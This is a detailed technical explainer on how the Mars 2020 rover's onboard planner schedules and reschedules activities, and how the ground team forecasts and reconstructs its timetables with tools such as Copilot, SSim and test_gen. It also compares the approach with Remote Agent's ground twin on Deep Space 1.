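Because the visits form a single chain, the software only has to compare the clock with the next visit's window and doesn't need a network of bounds. This arrangement keeps the telescope busy after a failure, but it doesn't guarantee that every visit will run.

The planners control how far the timetable can shift by choosing the window in which each visit can start. Suppose they expect one visit to start at 12:00 and the next at 15:00, and the first fails at 12:20. If the second visit's window opened at 11:00, the telescope can turn to it immediately and start more than two hours ahead of the forecast. The visits after it may then move earlier too. If the second visit has to catch a planet crossing its star and can't start before 14:50, the telescope waits two and a half hours, but the later visits run as expected. A narrow window in the middle of the list therefore keeps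 the second half of the forecast accurate even if the first half doesn't go as planned. A relay pass at a fixed time has the same effect on a rover's plan.

### Perseverance's once-a-second adjustments

Perseverance, like Remote Agent, has separate programs for making a schedule and carrying it out. Gaines explains that making a schedule can take tens of seconds, while operators expect activities to start and stop within a couple of seconds of their scheduled times. A program that responds that quickly needs a high priority on the rover's 133-megahertz processor, which about 90 programs share. Making schedules at that priority would hold up other important programs, so another program, the Plan Controller, runs the schedule and checks it about once a second.

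OBP can adjust the timing of activities as the plan runs, which its developers call flexible execution. If the rover is idle, the controller looks for a later activity that could start now and pulls it forward. According to Reich and Chien, the activities it depends on must have finished, the rover must be in the right state with enough resources, and the time must be within the range that operators allowed. If an activity can't start on schedule, for example because the previous one is still running, the controller pushes it later. If an activity runs into a planned sleep, the rover can stay awake longer, within limits. The controller also measures the rover's temperatures to decide when heating has to start, so the warm-up is shorter on a warm afternoon.

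A dispatchable network comes with a guarantee, worked out in advance, that every activity in a consistent plan will run. Perseverance's controller instead adjusts an existing timetable and checks each activity's conditions when the time comes. A delayed activity may no longer fit, and if the delay is too long, the controller vetoes it. OBP then makes a new schedule for the rest of the plan, which may not have room for the activity. This approach accounts for energy and peak power as well as time, but it doesn't give operators the same guarantee.

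Operators can limit how much of a plan may change. The 2022 paper by Gaines and colleagues describes the first plans intended for OBP as "accordion" plans. Ground software would extract the main thread of activities from a conventional timetable and add constraints that kept them mostly in sequence each time the rover was awake. The thread could contract when activities finished early. These plans are close to flexible temporal plans in the original sense, because the ground had largely settled the activities and their order. The second release of OBP gave the rover more freedom to reorder activities.

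### Moving an activity or rescheduling everything

Instead of using flexible execution, OBP could have made a new schedule whenever an activity ended early or late. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Rescheduling and Flexible Execution Methods to Address Uncertainty*, Agrawal, Chi and colleagues (2021) built a mathematical model of how the two methods respond when activities run short or long, and tested it on synthetic plans and on plans of the kind they expected for the rover. According to Reich and Chien, the model estimates the reduction in makespan, the time from the start of the first activity to the end of the last. The results supported rescheduling in response to events instead of only at regular intervals, and they influenced the design of flexible execution.

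As a rough example, suppose an activity ends 13 minutes before its slot does, about the average in the example of five activities with fixed slots. If the rover reschedules only once an hour, it has a 13 in 60 chance of doing so during the gap. It would then recover half the gap on average, so the expected saving is about 1.4 minutes. If the early finish itself triggers a rescheduling that takes a minute, the rover recovers 12 minutes. If the controller simply pulls the next activity forward, the rover recovers nearly all 13.

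Most of the gain in this example comes from reacting to the early finish at all. Flexible execution adds only the last minute, and perhaps less on the real rover, where Gaines reports that scheduling took 6 seconds on average in the first year. Its larger benefit may be that OBP can reschedule less often. Gaines explains that the scheduler takes priority over the program that steers the rover autonomously, so frequent rescheduling would keep interrupting drives.

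Flexible execution also helps when OBP does reschedule. The scheduler has to decide in advance how long its calculation will take, because it can't change what happens while it runs. Reich and Chien say the team developed a way to predict that time for each run, but judged the gain too small to justify more flight software. OBP sets aside a fixed period instead. If the scheduler finishes sooner, the controller can start the next activity early.

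Agrawal and colleagues did this work while helping to design OBP. Makespan measures only the time saved, not how well operators could forecast the result. A plan that finishes an hour early on half of the days and on time on the others has a good average makespan, but its handover time is hard to forecast.

The order of activities is easier to forecast when the controller only pulls or pushes them than when OBP reschedules. Pulling and pushing keep activities in order, unless the controller finds a later one that can fill a gap, and no activity starts outside its permitted range. A scientist who needs a low sun can therefore give an observation a narrow range, at the risk of losing it if the rover is busy. Once the controller vetoes an activity and OBP reschedules, the remaining activities may change order or, if they are optional, be dropped. The operators can then rely only on the ranges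 and dependencies they sent.

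## A repeatable onboard scheduler: the Mars 2020 Onboard Planner

When OBP reschedules, it discards the old timetable for everything that isn't about to start and builds a new one. Operators who want to predict what the rover will do in a sol therefore need to know what information OBP uses, how it builds a timetable and what makes it reschedule.

### The plan file

Operators send OBP a plan file instead of a master sequence. The file contains limits for the whole plan and a list of up to 100 activities. In Rabideau and Benowitz's 2017 prototype, the limits covered the battery's lowest charge during the plan, its charge at handover and the amount of data the rover could produce before handover. The file also named the next plan, so OBP could switch to it at handover without contact with Earth.

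Besides each activity's predicted duration, energy and data volume, the file gives its peak power, the number of sequence engines it needs and the parts of the rover that must be warm. Operators specify one or more ranges of start times, each with its own cutoff time. To keep two activities, such as driving and using the arm, from overlapping, they set the same flag on both.

Operators can also make one activity depend on another. Parjan and Gaines describe three forms of this dependency in OBP's first release: the earlier activity must have succeeded, must have finished (successfully or not), or must have either finished or never been scheduled. The choice determines how far a failure spreads. In one of their tests, activities A, B, C and D formed a chain, and B ran so long that C missed its cutoff. The rover didn't run D when D required C to have finished, but it did when D required C to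 have either finished or never been scheduled.

Each activity has a priority, and every optional activity ranks below every mandatory one. An activity must rank below anything it depends on, because otherwise OBP would consider it first and reject it. Rabideau and Benowitz's team debated whether the rover should sort the activities itself, but left this to the ground so that the sorting could not override the order the operators wanted.

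In the prototype, OBP could schedule a mandatory activity even if it would take the battery's charge below the limit set for handover. So operators forecasting the charge at handover could not treat that limit as a guaranteed minimum.

### Building a timetable

Gaines (2022), in *The Mars 2020 On-Board Planner*, a talk given before the software went into use, sets out the algorithm in this order:

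1. OBP reads the rover's current state, including its battery charge and which activities have finished.
2. It puts the communication windows on the timetable, then the activities that are about to start.
3. It takes the remaining activity with the highest priority and finds the start times that the activity's own constraints, the data limit and the shared equipment allow.
4. If the activity needs warm parts, OBP adds heating before and during it.
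5. It keeps only the start times that the battery can support, and adds periods of waking time where the activity needs them.
6. It combines any heating that overlaps with heating already on the timetable, and places the activity.
7. It repeats steps 3 to 6 for each remaining activity. At the end, it adds more waking time if the battery would otherwise exceed its maximum charge.

For these checks, OBP keeps a timeline for each resource, which is a forecast of its level for the rest of the plan. When OBP places an activity, it updates every timeline that the activity affects. For example, an activity's battery use lowers the rate of charging while the activity runs. Rabideau and Benowitz's prototype found the permitted start times by temporarily adding the activity at each point where a timeline changed and checking whether it broke a limit. It then kept the times that passed on every timeline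 and normally chose the earliest.

Suppose OBP has to place a 60-minute drive that may start between 10:00 and 14:00. A relay pass from 11:30 to 12:00 rules out starting between 10:30 and 12:00, because the drive would overlap it. OBP has already placed arm work from 12:00 to 12:40, which rules out starting then. The drive also depends on an observation that should end at 10:45, which rules out starting between 10:00 and 10:30. The earliest start is therefore 12:40. If the battery can't support a drive at that time, OBP looks for a later start that gives the rover time to sleep and recharge.

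In the prototype, the rover was asleep by default, and OBP added waking time only for activities that needed it, to save as much energy as possible for lower-priority activities it had not yet placed. In *Using a Model of Scheduler Runtime to Improve the Effectiveness of Scheduling*, Bhaskaran, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) found that the resulting schedule depends heavily on the battery's charge at the start of the plan. When they ran the scheduler on invented plans with a low starting charge, it had the rover wake for one activity, sleep to recharge, and wake again for the next. A forecast that gets the starting charge wrong can therefore be wrong about the pattern of sleeping and waking for the whole sol.

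Within a run, OBP never moves or deletes an activity it has already placed, and it doesn't check whether a placement will leave room for activities further down the list. In the next run, though, it may give any activity that hasn't started a different time.

### What makes OBP start over

Reich and Chien list the events that make OBP build a new timetable:

- A new plan takes control.
- The rover wakes up.
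- The Plan Controller vetoes an activity because it has waited too long to start.
- An activity fails, or the rover aborts it.
- An activity ends earlier or later than scheduled by more than a set amount.
- A timer runs out, which happens hourly while the rover is awake.

Chi, Chien and colleagues (2018), in *Embedding a Scheduler in Execution for a Planetary Rover*, distinguish between running a scheduler at fixed intervals, in response to events, and as a hybrid of the two. OBP is a hybrid. Reich and Chien report between 5 and 55 runs on a single sol.

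A throttle spaces out the planner's runs so that other programs get enough processor time. Without it, if several activities failed within a few minutes, each failure would trigger a run. The time of the next timetable therefore depends on when the planner last ran as well as on when something went wrong.

The commit window, the period that OBP sets aside for each calculation, keeps the old and new timetables from conflicting. Any activity that the old timetable would start during the window stays fixed, and OBP places everything else after the window.

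Suppose an activity ends early at 10:40 and OBP sets aside a minute. If the old timetable has an image starting at 10:40:30, the image stays scheduled, even if OBP would now schedule a drive instead. The drive can't start before 10:41. The Plan Controller can still veto the image.

Bhaskaran and colleagues explain that the length of the window matters because rescheduling uses up the rover's productive time. In 2020, the design allowed 60 seconds a run, and the team expected about 15 runs a sol. They estimated that the rover had about 183 productive minutes a sol after allowing for sleep, so 15 minutes of rescheduling would take up about 8 percent of that time.

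### Choices that help the ground reproduce a timetable

Engineers on Earth can reproduce the rover's timetable only if OBP gives the same result on their computers as on the rover's. Several parts of the design help with this, though the developers didn't choose all of them for that reason.

The most important feature for operators is the fixed search order, which the ground sets through the priorities. If an activity is missing from the timetable, operators can find the point at which OBP tried to schedule it and see which higher-priority activities had already taken the time or energy it needed. Rabideau and Benowitz say they did not develop a more sophisticated algorithm partly because they wanted a system that was "relatively predictable to the operators".

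The calculation also always finishes. Heating made this harder to guarantee because its duration depends on when it starts. To have the wheel motors warm at noon, OBP has to find a start time that gives the heater exactly long enough. An early design used a root-finding algorithm to search for that time by successive approximation. According to Reich and Chien, the team replaced it with a table that gives the answer directly, partly to guarantee that the program would finish. The team then proved that the whole scheduler finishes by showing that the size of the input limits the amount of work in every part.

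Limiting the running time is harder. Reich and Chien give a formula for the number of steps a run could take. For n activities and p periods of preheating, its largest term is

(8 + 128(1 + p)³) × n³,

so doubling the number of activities could make a run up to eight times as long. Bhaskaran and colleagues found that typical plans did much better. With 60 activities that couldn't overlap and a well-charged battery, the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of activities. It grew faster when charge was low, and fastest when the activities also needed heating.

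A firm limit on running time matters to the ground because a run that took too long could make the timetable hard to predict. Rabideau and Benowitz considered a version that would drop the lowest-priority activities when time ran out. The timetable would then have depended on how busy the rover's processor was at that moment, which engineers on Earth would have had great difficulty reproducing.

The commit window has a fixed length, but Bhaskaran and colleagues tested two ways of adjusting it to each run. One predicted the running time from features of the plan, such as the battery charge and the number of activities OBP had placed in the last run. The other assumed that a run would take as long as the previous one. To ensure that only 5 percent of predictions were too short, they had to multiply the first method's predictions by 2.7 and the second's by 1.3. Both methods shortened the window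 late in the sol, when few activities were left to schedule. In many cases, though, the Plan Controller recovered most of the time lost to the fixed window, and the team kept it.

The fixed window saves flight software and probably also makes the rover's timetables easier to reproduce on the ground. An adjustable window based on the previous running time would have made each timetable depend on how fast the rover's processor had recently run. A ground computer runs the same code much faster, so it would have needed the rover's actual running times. With a fixed window, it needs only the window's length, which the operators already have.

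### Choices made for the slow processor

Other features of OBP, most clearly its lack of backtracking, exist mainly because the rover's processor is slow. Gaines says that not backtracking makes the planner less able to find a complete schedule but greatly reduces calculation. It also makes the result easier to trace, since engineers can follow one pass down the list. But it makes forecasting harder when a small change lets a high-priority activity take a slot that a lower-priority one needed.

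OBP also simplifies the temperature forecast by dividing the day into intervals and treating the temperature as constant within each one. Gaines gives 15 minutes as an example, while Parjan and Gaines give 10. This creates small jumps in the predicted heating time. If the table lists 40 minutes of motor heating for starts before 09:45 and 30 minutes for later starts, moving the start by one minute can change the prediction by ten minutes.

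To keep runs short, OBP considers only a limited number of activities at a time. It takes the highest-ranked ones that have yet to run and holds the rest in a "hopper", moving them up as others finish. In a test that Parjan and Gaines report, the plan had 20 activities and the limit was 10, so OBP's first timetable contained only the top 10 and the relay passes. An operator who did not find an optional activity in an early onboard timetable could therefore wrongly conclude that OBP had rejected it. The developers had planned this feature for the second release, but moved it to the first when trials showed that plans covering several sols needed more activities than expected. Gaines explains that the limit has to be large enough to include all mandatory activities, because otherwise OBP might give their energy to something else.

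Rescheduling in response to events also saves processing time, since OBP doesn't have to run every few minutes in case something has changed. But it makes the times of the runs much harder to predict than if they came at fixed intervals. Operators have to forecast when activities will fail or finish early to know when OBP could next change the plan.

### How an early finish can lose an activity

OBP's method can drop an activity even when the rover is ahead of schedule. In the following example, activities A, B and C can't overlap with one another or with a relay pass from 11:30 to 12:00. A is already running and should end at 11:00. B has priority 1 and takes 45 minutes. C has priority 2, takes 30 minutes and must start by 11:15.

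In the forecast, OBP considers B first. B does not fit in the 30 minutes between the end of A and the relay pass, so OBP schedules it for 12:00. C then fits into the gap from 11:00 to 11:30, and the operators expect both B and C to run.

If A ends at 10:40 instead, there are 50 minutes before the pass. OBP again considers B first, and B now fits, so it runs from 10:40 to 11:25. C can no longer start by 11:15, so the rover loses it. Both would have fitted if C had gone first, but OBP doesn't look ahead to C when it places B.

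| A ends | B runs | C runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10:40 | 10:40–11:25 | no |
| 10:50 | 12:00–12:45 | 10:50–11:20 |
| 11:00 | 12:00–12:45 | 11:00–11:30 |
| 11:10 | 12:00–12:45 | no |

C runs only if A ends after 10:45 and no later than 11:00. The forecast is at the edge of that range, since C would run into the relay pass if A took even a minute longer. An activity like this is brittle, because a small change in timing causes the rover to drop it.

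An early finish is also more likely. Bhaskaran and colleagues based their simulations on data from Curiosity and assumed that activities take about 70 percent of their predicted time on average. If A started at 10:00 and was predicted to take an hour, it would end at 10:42 on average, and B would take the slot. A forecast based on predicted durations would include C, even though the rover would not run it on an average day.

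These times leave out the commit window, which would delay B by up to a minute. They are also based on OBP building a new timetable when A ends. If A finished only a few minutes early, the Plan Controller could instead start C earlier and keep the original order.

The operators could protect C by ranking it above B. In this example B would still run, because it can always run after the relay pass. But the priority also determines which activity gets the energy when there isn't enough for both, and the operators may have ranked B first because they care about it more. They could instead keep the ranking and forbid B to start before 12:00. OBP would still reserve energy for B first, and C could run whenever A finished by 11:00. But B could then never use time that A left over, even on a day when A finished early enough for both.

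### Graham's anomalies

Ronald Graham described this kind of effect in *Bounds on Multiprocessing Timing Anomalies* (1969). He showed that when each machine starts the first available task on a fixed list as soon as it is free, shortening every task can make the whole job take longer.

In his best-known example, three machines have nine tasks, which take 3, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9 units of time. Task 9 can't start until task 1 is finished, and tasks 5 to 8 can't start until task 4 is finished. The job takes 12 units. If every task becomes one unit shorter, it takes 13.

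With the original times, task 1 ends at time 3 and task 4 at time 4. Between those times, task 9, the longest, is the only task ready to start, so it starts at time 3. With the shorter times, tasks 1 and 4 both end at time 2. Tasks 5, 6 and 7 come before task 9 on the list and take all three machines, so task 9 has to wait until time 5 and ends at time 13.

In the rover's case, B corresponds to tasks 5 to 7. It is higher on the list, and the early finish makes it eligible for a slot that it couldn't otherwise have used. Graham also proved that, with m machines, shortening the tasks can't make the job more than 2 − 1/m times as long, or 5/3 times as long for three machines.

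This limit is of little help to rover operators, because Graham's tasks had no deadlines and a task that lost its place still ran later. An activity on Mars may have to start before the light changes or the rover drives away, so a delay can mean that it doesn't run at all. A slower heater or a lower battery charge can also change the order of activities, and Graham's model includes neither. But operators know when a relay pass is coming, so they can check in advance whether the wrong activity might fit in the gap before it.

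### Repairing a plan or rebuilding it

OBP could have avoided losing C by changing the old timetable as little as possible. That timetable, with C at 11:00 and B at 12:00, was still valid when A ended at 10:40, so a planner that only fixed problems would have left it unchanged.

CASPER, an earlier JPL planner that controlled the Earth Observing One satellite for more than 12 years, uses a method called iterative repair. Broadly, it keeps its current plan and updates it with the latest information from the spacecraft. It then looks for conflicts, such as two activities that need the same instrument, and removes them one by one by moving, adding or deleting activities.

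Maria Fox, Alfonso Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan Stability*, compared repairing a plan with building a new one. They measured the distance between two plans by counting the actions that appear in only one of them, and treated a smaller distance as greater stability. In their experiments, repair produced more stable plans than replanning and could also be faster.

By this measure, rebuilding the rover's plan after A's early finish gives a distance of 1, because the new plan omits C, while repair gives 0. But the measure doesn't count changes in start times. If the rebuilt plan had kept C and moved B forward by 80 minutes, the distance would also have been 0, although the rover's heating and battery charge would have differed considerably from the forecast. Operators who budget power would need a second measure, such as the total change in start times.

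Stability also has a drawback, because a planner that only repairs conflicts leaves the rover idle from 10:40 to 11:00 unless something else moves C earlier. OBP combines the two approaches to some extent, rebuilding the timetable only when the Plan Controller's small adjustments aren't enough.

The two methods also differ in what engineers need to reproduce a timetable. Each repaired timetable depends on the one before it, so to reproduce the tenth timetable of a sol, engineers would need the ninth as well as the rover's state. OBP rebuilds its timetable on each run, so its tenth depends on the plan file, the rover's state at that moment and any activities that have already started or are about to. Rebuilding therefore makes a timetable easier to explain afterwards, but it can make the timetable harder to forecast, because each run may rearrange all the remaining activities.

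Operators can make the schedule more stable through the constraints they send. Parjan and Gaines note that when each activity must wait until the previous one has either finished or failed to be scheduled, OBP can't move activities around much, and losing one activity doesn't cause the rest to be lost. They tested this arrangement because the rover's driving team planned to use it.

### The flight record

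Chien reports that by 25 September 2025 OBP had run 384 plans covering 656 sols. It had built 10,688 timetables and carried out 11,864 activities the team had requested, about 18 a sol. On those sols the rover drove 17.4 kilometres, took more than 105,000 images and collected eight rock cores. Reich and Chien counted 429 sols by 29 January 2025, so OBP ran on 227 of the roughly 233 sols between the two dates.

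The newest figures come from the abstract of Chien's talk for an astronautics congress in October 2026. As of December 2025, OBP had run more than 400 plans over more than 700 sols, and the rover had driven more than 20 kilometres under OBP's control. OBP was still revising its timetable about 16 times a day.

Requested activities are a minority of those the planner manages. In OBP's first year, according to Gaines, the rover carried out more than 7,000 requested activities and more than 22,000 in all. Heating and periods of waking probably account for most of the difference. Operators who forecast a sol therefore have to predict many activities that nobody put in the plan.

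All these counts come from the team that built OBP, and they measure how much the rover did, not how often its actions matched the ground's forecast. The closest figure to that is from Chien's informal analysis, in which 96 percent of the optional activities ran successfully. A forecaster who assumed that every optional activity would run would have been right almost every time, although operators might have expected these activities to be the hardest part of a plan to forecast. The figure doesn't cover when the activities ran, and operators may have added them mainly on sols when they expected energy to spare.

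Gaines counts five anomalies in the first year that involved flaws in OBP's software. In two of them, the rover lost activities. In one case, an activity wasn't scheduled, partly because of the software. In the other, the team started a plan in an unusual way, through a relay orbiter, and the software rejected the plan file. On some other occasions, OBP didn't schedule an activity at the expected time but fit it in later. By February 2025, Reich and Chien reported six anomalies in flight, compared with 59 problems found in testing.

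## Running a copy of the onboard planner on the ground

Operators can forecast the timetables of Perseverance's onboard planner (OBP) by running its scheduling algorithm on Earth. The rover's team has several of these ground copies. It runs some before sending a plan, using predictions of the rover's battery charge, temperatures and activity durations. It runs others afterwards, using the values OBP worked from, which the rover has sent back. Reconstructing a timetable is therefore much easier than forecasting one, even with the same software.

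### Copilot drafts a timetable

A plan begins in COCPIT, the team's planning tool. The planners pick activities from a dictionary where engineers have recorded the equipment each activity uses, the rover state it requires (the drill stowed, for instance) and the state it leaves the rover in. They add time windows and dependencies, then call a ground scheduler named Copilot. As Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) explain in *Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover*, Copilot gives every activity a definite start time and adds the wake-ups, shutdowns and heating they need. COCPIT displays the result and marks any activity that didn't fit.

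Copilot schedules activities with a program called Surrogate, which uses the same algorithms as OBP, according to Hazelrig and colleagues. Like OBP, Surrogate never moves an activity after placing it, although computers on the ground are fast enough to allow this. Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020), in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, estimate that the rover runs its scheduler several thousand times more slowly than a typical laptop. Backtracking would probably give Copilot better timetables, but the developers ruled it out because they wanted Copilot to prepare the team for the onboard scheduler.

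A ground scheduler better than OBP would also have made worse forecasts. In the earlier example, where an activity finishes at 10:40, OBP gives the free slot to activity B and drops activity C. A scheduler that looked ahead would fit in both, so the operators would promise the scientists an observation that the rover was going to drop.

Copilot uses its spare computing power before and after the scheduling run instead. It sets the activities' initial priorities by rules of thumb, then adjusts them with a "squeaky wheel" method, which raises the priority of activities that didn't fit and tries again. The ground software also adds constraints that the planners didn't ask for, such as one that keeps an activity from running when its mechanism is too cold.

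Some additions protect brittle activities. Suppose an observation must start by 11:00 and needs a 40-minute warm-up. OBP would wake the rover at 10:10 and start the observation at 10:50. On a cold morning the warm-up might take 55 minutes, and the rover would miss the deadline by 5 minutes. The ground software can add an artificial activity that makes the rover wake and start heating at 9:50, so that even a 55-minute warm-up ends by 10:45. On a normal morning the rover uses extra energy keeping the instrument warm. This change to the plan makes the forecast more reliable without improving the temperature prediction.

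Copilot's last step is to write the plan file in the binary format the flight software reads. OBP calculates its own start times from the file, so Copilot's timetable is only a first forecast of what OBP will do.

The file is also slightly less detailed than the plan in COCPIT, because one entry can cover a block of several activities. The ground tools have to combine the activities' separate time windows into one window for the block. Suppose a block consists of a 40-minute panorama that may run between 10:00 and 12:00, followed by a 30-minute dust measurement that may run between 11:00 and 14:00. The tools originally allowed a block to run only when all its activities' windows overlapped. These windows overlap only from 11:00 to 12:00, which is too short for the 70-minute block, so OBP could never schedule it.

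If the tools instead account for when each activity should begin within the block, the block can start between 10:20 and 11:20. This works as long as the panorama takes about as long as expected. If the block starts at 10:20 and the panorama takes only 30 minutes, the dust measurement begins at 10:50, ten minutes too early. Hazelrig and colleagues report that the science teams found the original rule "draconian" and accepted a looser one that should work 99 percent of the time. They give no count to support that figure, so it seems to be an expectation.

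### SSim simulates the sol

*Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) reports that Copilot can predict the onboard scheduler's behaviour because it can simulate how a plan runs as well as schedule it. Before uplink, though, the team runs the whole command load in SSim, a more faithful simulator built from modules of the real flight software. Connell and colleagues explain that SSim checks the plan file, builds a timetable from it, and then simulates the activities and the rescheduling that follows.

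The rescheduling matters because a single timetable from the start of the plan can't show what happens after the first activity ends late. SSim produces the whole series of timetables in the same format as the rover's telemetry, so operators can view the forecast and the real sol in the same dashboard.

SSim also needs a starting point, which it takes from telemetry. A new feature of Perseverance's ground system let engineers load data from the flight software directly into a simulator. But the telemetry is already old when the new plan takes control. If the planners' latest data left the rover at 16:00 and the new plan starts at 10:00 the next morning, SSim first has to simulate the 18 hours in between, including any evening observations, the overnight recharge and the morning's heating. An error in simulating those hours changes the battery charge and temperatures that SSim predicts for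 the start of the new plan. The gap is longer on restricted sols, when the planners have to work from older data.

SSim can show operators whether the rover will accept the plan file, whether the constraints leave room for every mandatory activity, and how the flight software would respond to a simulated delay, but it can't predict whether that delay will happen. The team settled for simulating the most likely sol, so the usual forecast shows one of many possible series of timetables.

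### Reconstructing a timetable

When the rover sends back its data, the engineers can replace most of the predictions with records. For each scheduling run, OBP produces a report called PlanSummary, which contains the whole timetable, the state of every activity, and the conditions before and after the run. The report therefore covers both what had already happened and what OBP had scheduled next.

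The rover doesn't send every step of the calculation, because relay capacity is limited. OBP places one activity after another, so a plan with 30 activities and 16 runs could have as many as 480 intermediate timetables. Engineers regenerate them on Earth with a diagnostic tool called test_gen, which needs only the recorded starting conditions to rerun the scheduling code. Reich and Chien say the tool gives a full trace of the scheduling steps and reconstructs OBP's internal forecasts of energy, peak power and equipment use.

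Suppose OBP left out a set of photographs at 13:00. The trace might show that the battery needed at least 60 percent charge after the photographs, and that OBP, starting from a recorded 63 percent, calculated that only 59 percent would remain. Engineers could then change the starting charge to 64 percent, rerun the code and confirm that the photographs would have gone ahead. They can't learn from the scheduler why the battery was at 63 percent, so they have to look at how much energy the heaters, motors and instruments used that morning.

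Because OBP is deterministic, test_gen should reproduce the recorded timetable exactly if it has every input. A mismatch would mean that the engineers were missing an input or that the ground code differed from the code on the rover. Reich and Chien don't report how often, if ever, mismatches occurred.

Under master sequences, engineers could treat the plan they had sent as a good enough record of the sol, but with OBP they can't. Another tool, AutoRML, therefore copies the plan and changes the activity times to match the latest telemetry, producing an as-run plan that engineers can open in COCPIT.

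The as-run plan helps engineers tell a schedule change from a fault. Suppose the ground plan had a drive at 12:40 and OBP moved it to 11:20. An engineer who compared the rover's electricity use with the original plan would find a large unexplained load at 11:20 and almost none at 12:40. Connell and colleagues explain that the team instead uses the as-run plan to calculate the expected load. The team also uses it to give SSim the last known state of the schedule, so each forecast starts from the previous sol's record.

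A planner that adapts well can also hide a real fault. If a heater weakens, OBP can heat for longer and start the next activity later, and every activity may still succeed. JPL's description of research on operations tools for other autonomous spacecraft lists finding anomalies that onboard decisions might hide as one of the ground team's jobs. Comparing the forecast with the as-run plan could reveal the weak heater if warm-ups started taking longer than predicted on sol after sol.

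The four tools differ most in where their inputs come from:

| Tool | When the team uses it | Inputs | What it can reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | While drafting the plan | Predictions | A likely timetable for the plan |
| SSim | Before uplink | The latest telemetry, carried forward with predictions | The series of timetables on one simulated sol |
| test_gen | After downlink | Conditions recorded on the rover | The steps by which OBP built a timetable |
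| AutoRML | After downlink | Reported activity times and the latest onboard schedule | The plan as it ran, without the scheduler's reasons |

### Where forecast and flight part

Connell and colleagues name three differences between SSim and the rover. SSim reschedules at different moments because its activities have different durations, it uses a predicted battery charge, and it relies entirely on predicted temperatures.

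The durations affect how often OBP reschedules as well as when activities start. Suppose SSim simulates a drive from 12:00 to 14:00, followed by photographs. On Mars the drive fails at 12:50. OBP builds a new timetable within a minute or so and may take the photographs more than an hour early. The forecast contains no timetable for 12:50, because the simulated drive was still running then. Every later OBP run on Mars then starts from a different list of remaining activities than the corresponding run in the simulation.

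Some difference of this kind is almost certain. If each of 18 activities in a sol had an independent 20 percent chance of ending far enough off schedule to trigger a new run, the probability that none did would be 0.8¹⁸, or about 2 percent. SSim would therefore get the exact series of runs wrong on nearly every sol. Many of the extra runs would only move activities by a few minutes, especially when the operators had fixed their order, so a forecast can have the wrong number of timetables and still predict the sol's activities correctly.

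Errors in battery charge grow differently. Each time OBP reschedules on the rover, it gets a fresh estimate of the charge from other flight software. SSim has to calculate the charge from predicted electricity use, so small errors add up. If the model overestimates the rover's average consumption by 10 watts, its forecast of the charge is 120 watt-hours too low after 12 hours. By the rule of thumb from the Curiosity study, that is enough energy to keep an idle rover awake for more than an hour.

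Hazelrig and colleagues describe a ground power model that predicts too little spare energy because it still allows for a lot of idle time. Operators work around this by marking some activities as optional, because the model doesn't count the energy that optional activities use. The onboard planner then tends to run them even when the ground model predicted no energy for them. Operators who know about the bias can use it, but a scientist who read the power forecast literally would expect far fewer optional observations than the rover carries out.

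The temperature forecast affects both timing and energy. In the example plan from Agrawal and colleagues' paper on Crosscheck, a tool that explains Copilot's schedules, warming the wheel motors takes about 232 watt-hours and warming the arm takes about 162. If both took 10 percent longer at the same power, the rover would use about 39 watt-hours more than predicted before driving or using its arm.

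Some heating is hard to predict even when the weather forecast is right. Reich and Chien point out that control of the heaters passes between the flight computer and a separate electronics unit when heating overlaps with sleep. If the rover interrupts a warm-up, engineers can't be sure how far the heat has spread into the mechanism, or how much more heating it needs. The developers also had to build workarounds into OBP for limits of the rover's existing software and hardware. According to Hazelrig and colleagues, users can't see these workarounds, which reduce the safety margins, sometimes to below zero. The rover therefore sometimes seems not to "obey the laws of physics".

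### Measuring the agreement

There appears to be no published measure of how well the ground copies' forecasts match the sols that follow. Connell and colleagues, Hazelrig and colleagues, and Reich and Chien all describe the copies without saying how often a forecast was right. The mission's long use of the tools suggests the forecasts are good enough to plan with, because SSim has simulated command loads since landing and the team hasn't gone back to master sequences for normal planning. But that record doesn't show how large the errors usually are, or how much margin the team adds to cover them.

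The engineers probably have the data to compare SSim's forecast with the as-run plan for each sol. They could count the activities that appear in only one of the two and record the errors in start times and in the battery charge at handover. They could then rerun SSim with the actual durations, and again with the recorded charge and temperatures added.

If the first forecast contained the right activities in the right order on 70 of 100 sols, the second on 88 and the third on 98, better duration estimates would be the most useful improvement. The two sols that the third forecast got wrong would point to a fault in the copy or an unrecorded input. A single score of 70 percent would combine these causes and could make a faithful copy look unreliable.

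### Remote Agent's ground twin

Predicting an onboard planner's choices by running its own code goes back at least to Remote Agent on Deep Space 1. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), a report by the developers, explains that the spacecraft's operators were less comfortable with the planner than with Remote Agent's other parts. The developers therefore ran an identical "ground twin" of the planner, partly to build the operators' confidence.

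The planner depended on the navigation software for which asteroids to photograph, and on the attitude control software for how long the probe would take to turn towards them. The ground twin therefore ran with a testbed called Papabed, which had the same software as the spacecraft but different hardware. The twin could also follow the experiment by reading the live telemetry.

Operators still needed a list of expected events, because the engineers responsible for the engine or the camera had to be at their consoles when Remote Agent used that equipment. The developers produced a Predicted Events File, which listed the planned high-level actions and the individual commands Remote Agent would issue to carry them out.

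On 16 May 1999, the day before the experiment, the team ran the planner on Papabed under what it believed were the same conditions as in flight. Unlike OBP, Remote Agent's planner could backtrack, undoing earlier choices and trying others. When it ran on the spacecraft the next day, it backtracked much more often than it had on the ground. If it had backtracked for too long, it might not have produced a plan in the time allowed.

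The engineers followed the search on a graph of how deep the planner had got against how many options it had tried, which they could compare with the graph from the ground run. The planner still produced a correct plan. They later traced the difference between the two runs to a file of asteroid targets that wasn't the same on the spacecraft and on Papabed, so the ground copy had solved a slightly different problem.

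Better inputs wouldn't have helped the engineers predict what happened the next morning. At about 7:00 on 18 May, they noticed that Remote Agent hadn't shut down the engine as planned. Two parts of the executive were each waiting for the other, a condition known as deadlock. This could happen only if they ran in a particular order, which depended on tiny differences in timing. That order had never come up in thousands of runs on the ground, even though the ground software had the same flaw. OBP's scheduling calculation is much easier to reproduce than this kind of fault, because it doesn't depend on which program runs first.

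The team stopped the experiment, prepared a shorter one overnight and ran it on 21 May. This time a message from the flight software got lost on board, so Remote Agent had the wrong state for the engine, which turned out to be harmless. A ground copy that received the message would have had a different engine state from Remote Agent's.

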